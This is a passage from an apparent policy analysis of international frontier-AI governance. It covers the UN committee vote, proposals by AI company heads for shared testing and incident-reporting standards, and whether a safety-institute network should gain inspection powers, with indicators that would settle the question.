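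Governments are unlikely to agree soon on who may inspect a data centre, because they are still divided over who should host discussions of AI. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), a UN committee voted 79 to 57 on 25 November, with 47 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution that supports the UN as a forum where governments can discuss civilian AI. The vote followed objections from the United States and the EU.

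### What the companies want

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for more international rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for warnings. He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe. His stated reason was that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone.

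Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common testing standards, a way to notify governments of serious incidents, and systems for states to verify one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). His verification proposal overlaps with the Call, but he did not describe who would inspect what.

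Both companies have commercial reasons to favour global rules. A common standard is cheaper to follow than dozens of national ones, and it would also bind their competitors. Calling for a treaty that may take years also costs them less than a strict domestic law next month would. These motives don't make the proposals wrong, and few companies ask for inspections of their own products. Governments can test the companies' sincerity by asking them to agree by contract now to the checks they recommend for everyone.

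Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share the full records of what their agents do, so that outsiders could learn from incidents. He also worried that a few companies and countries would control powerful AI, and an institution that admitted only large developers could make that worse.

### Would a binding body lose its members?

The best practical argument for the Network is that its lack of enforcement powers keeps the United States in it. Kratsios has warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". If the Network gained the power to inspect, the United States would probably leave. The remaining nine members would then have stronger rules but much less contact with the country where most frontier models come from.

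Nuclear history supports this argument only in part. Almost every state joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite its inspections, but several of the states whose membership mattered most stayed out or left. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. All four have nuclear weapons or are widely believed to have them.

A country can also stay in a voluntary body and contribute little. The American institute helped to lead the joint testing pilot in 2024, but it was the only member that did not take part in the agent exercise of July 2025. One published claim, that the United States has already withdrawn from joint testing, is true of that one exercise.

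The claim is misleading if it suggests that the United States left the Network or stopped working on its methods. US CAISI hosted the December 2025 meeting in San Diego and joined the consensus of February 2026, and the guidance that members completed in Seoul in July follows its draft closely. The Network has announced no joint exercise since the one the Americans missed, so nobody can yet tell whether their absence was a decision or an exception. The record shows that the American government is willing to help write the methods but has lately been less willing to run the tests alongside others.

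Governments could avoid the choice by leaving the Network as it is and building a separate institution for those who want one. Its members could use the Network's methods and add their own verification. American developers might have to cooperate if enough large markets made it a condition of sale, as the EU already can. But developers might show less to a friendly institute if they thought an inspector would hear about it. The EU AI Office can already impose fines, and the Network's other members have kept working with it, which suggests that sharing practice and enforcing rules can coexist. The Office has had its strongest powers only since August 2026, so this is early evidence.

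### What would settle the question

Several events in the next year or two could strengthen one side or the other.

| Question | Result that would favour sharing alone | Result that would favour a body with powers |
|---|---|---|
| Will the United States take part in the next joint exercise? | It runs tests and shares the results | It helps to write guidance but stays out of the tests |
| Will a developer delay a release on an institute's advice? | One does so at real cost, without a legal duty | Developers release on schedule despite serious findings |
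| What will the EU's formal requests reveal? | Little that the companies had not volunteered | Important facts that the companies had held back |
| What will cause the next serious incident? | A mistake that nobody knew how to avoid | A failure to follow published advice |
| How will developers outside the pledges behave? | They adopt much the same practices | They cut testing to gain on their rivals |
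| How will the United States and China respond to a plan for inspections? | Both refuse, and cooperation elsewhere suffers | Both accept at least limited checks |

A year without a serious incident would be weak evidence for either side. In the example of the ten developers, better practice at nine of them cut the yearly chance of an incident from 18% to 6%. A year without an incident would be likely either way, with an 82% chance without the improvement and a 94% chance with it. The developers' conduct before an incident is more informative, provided someone outside the company can see it.
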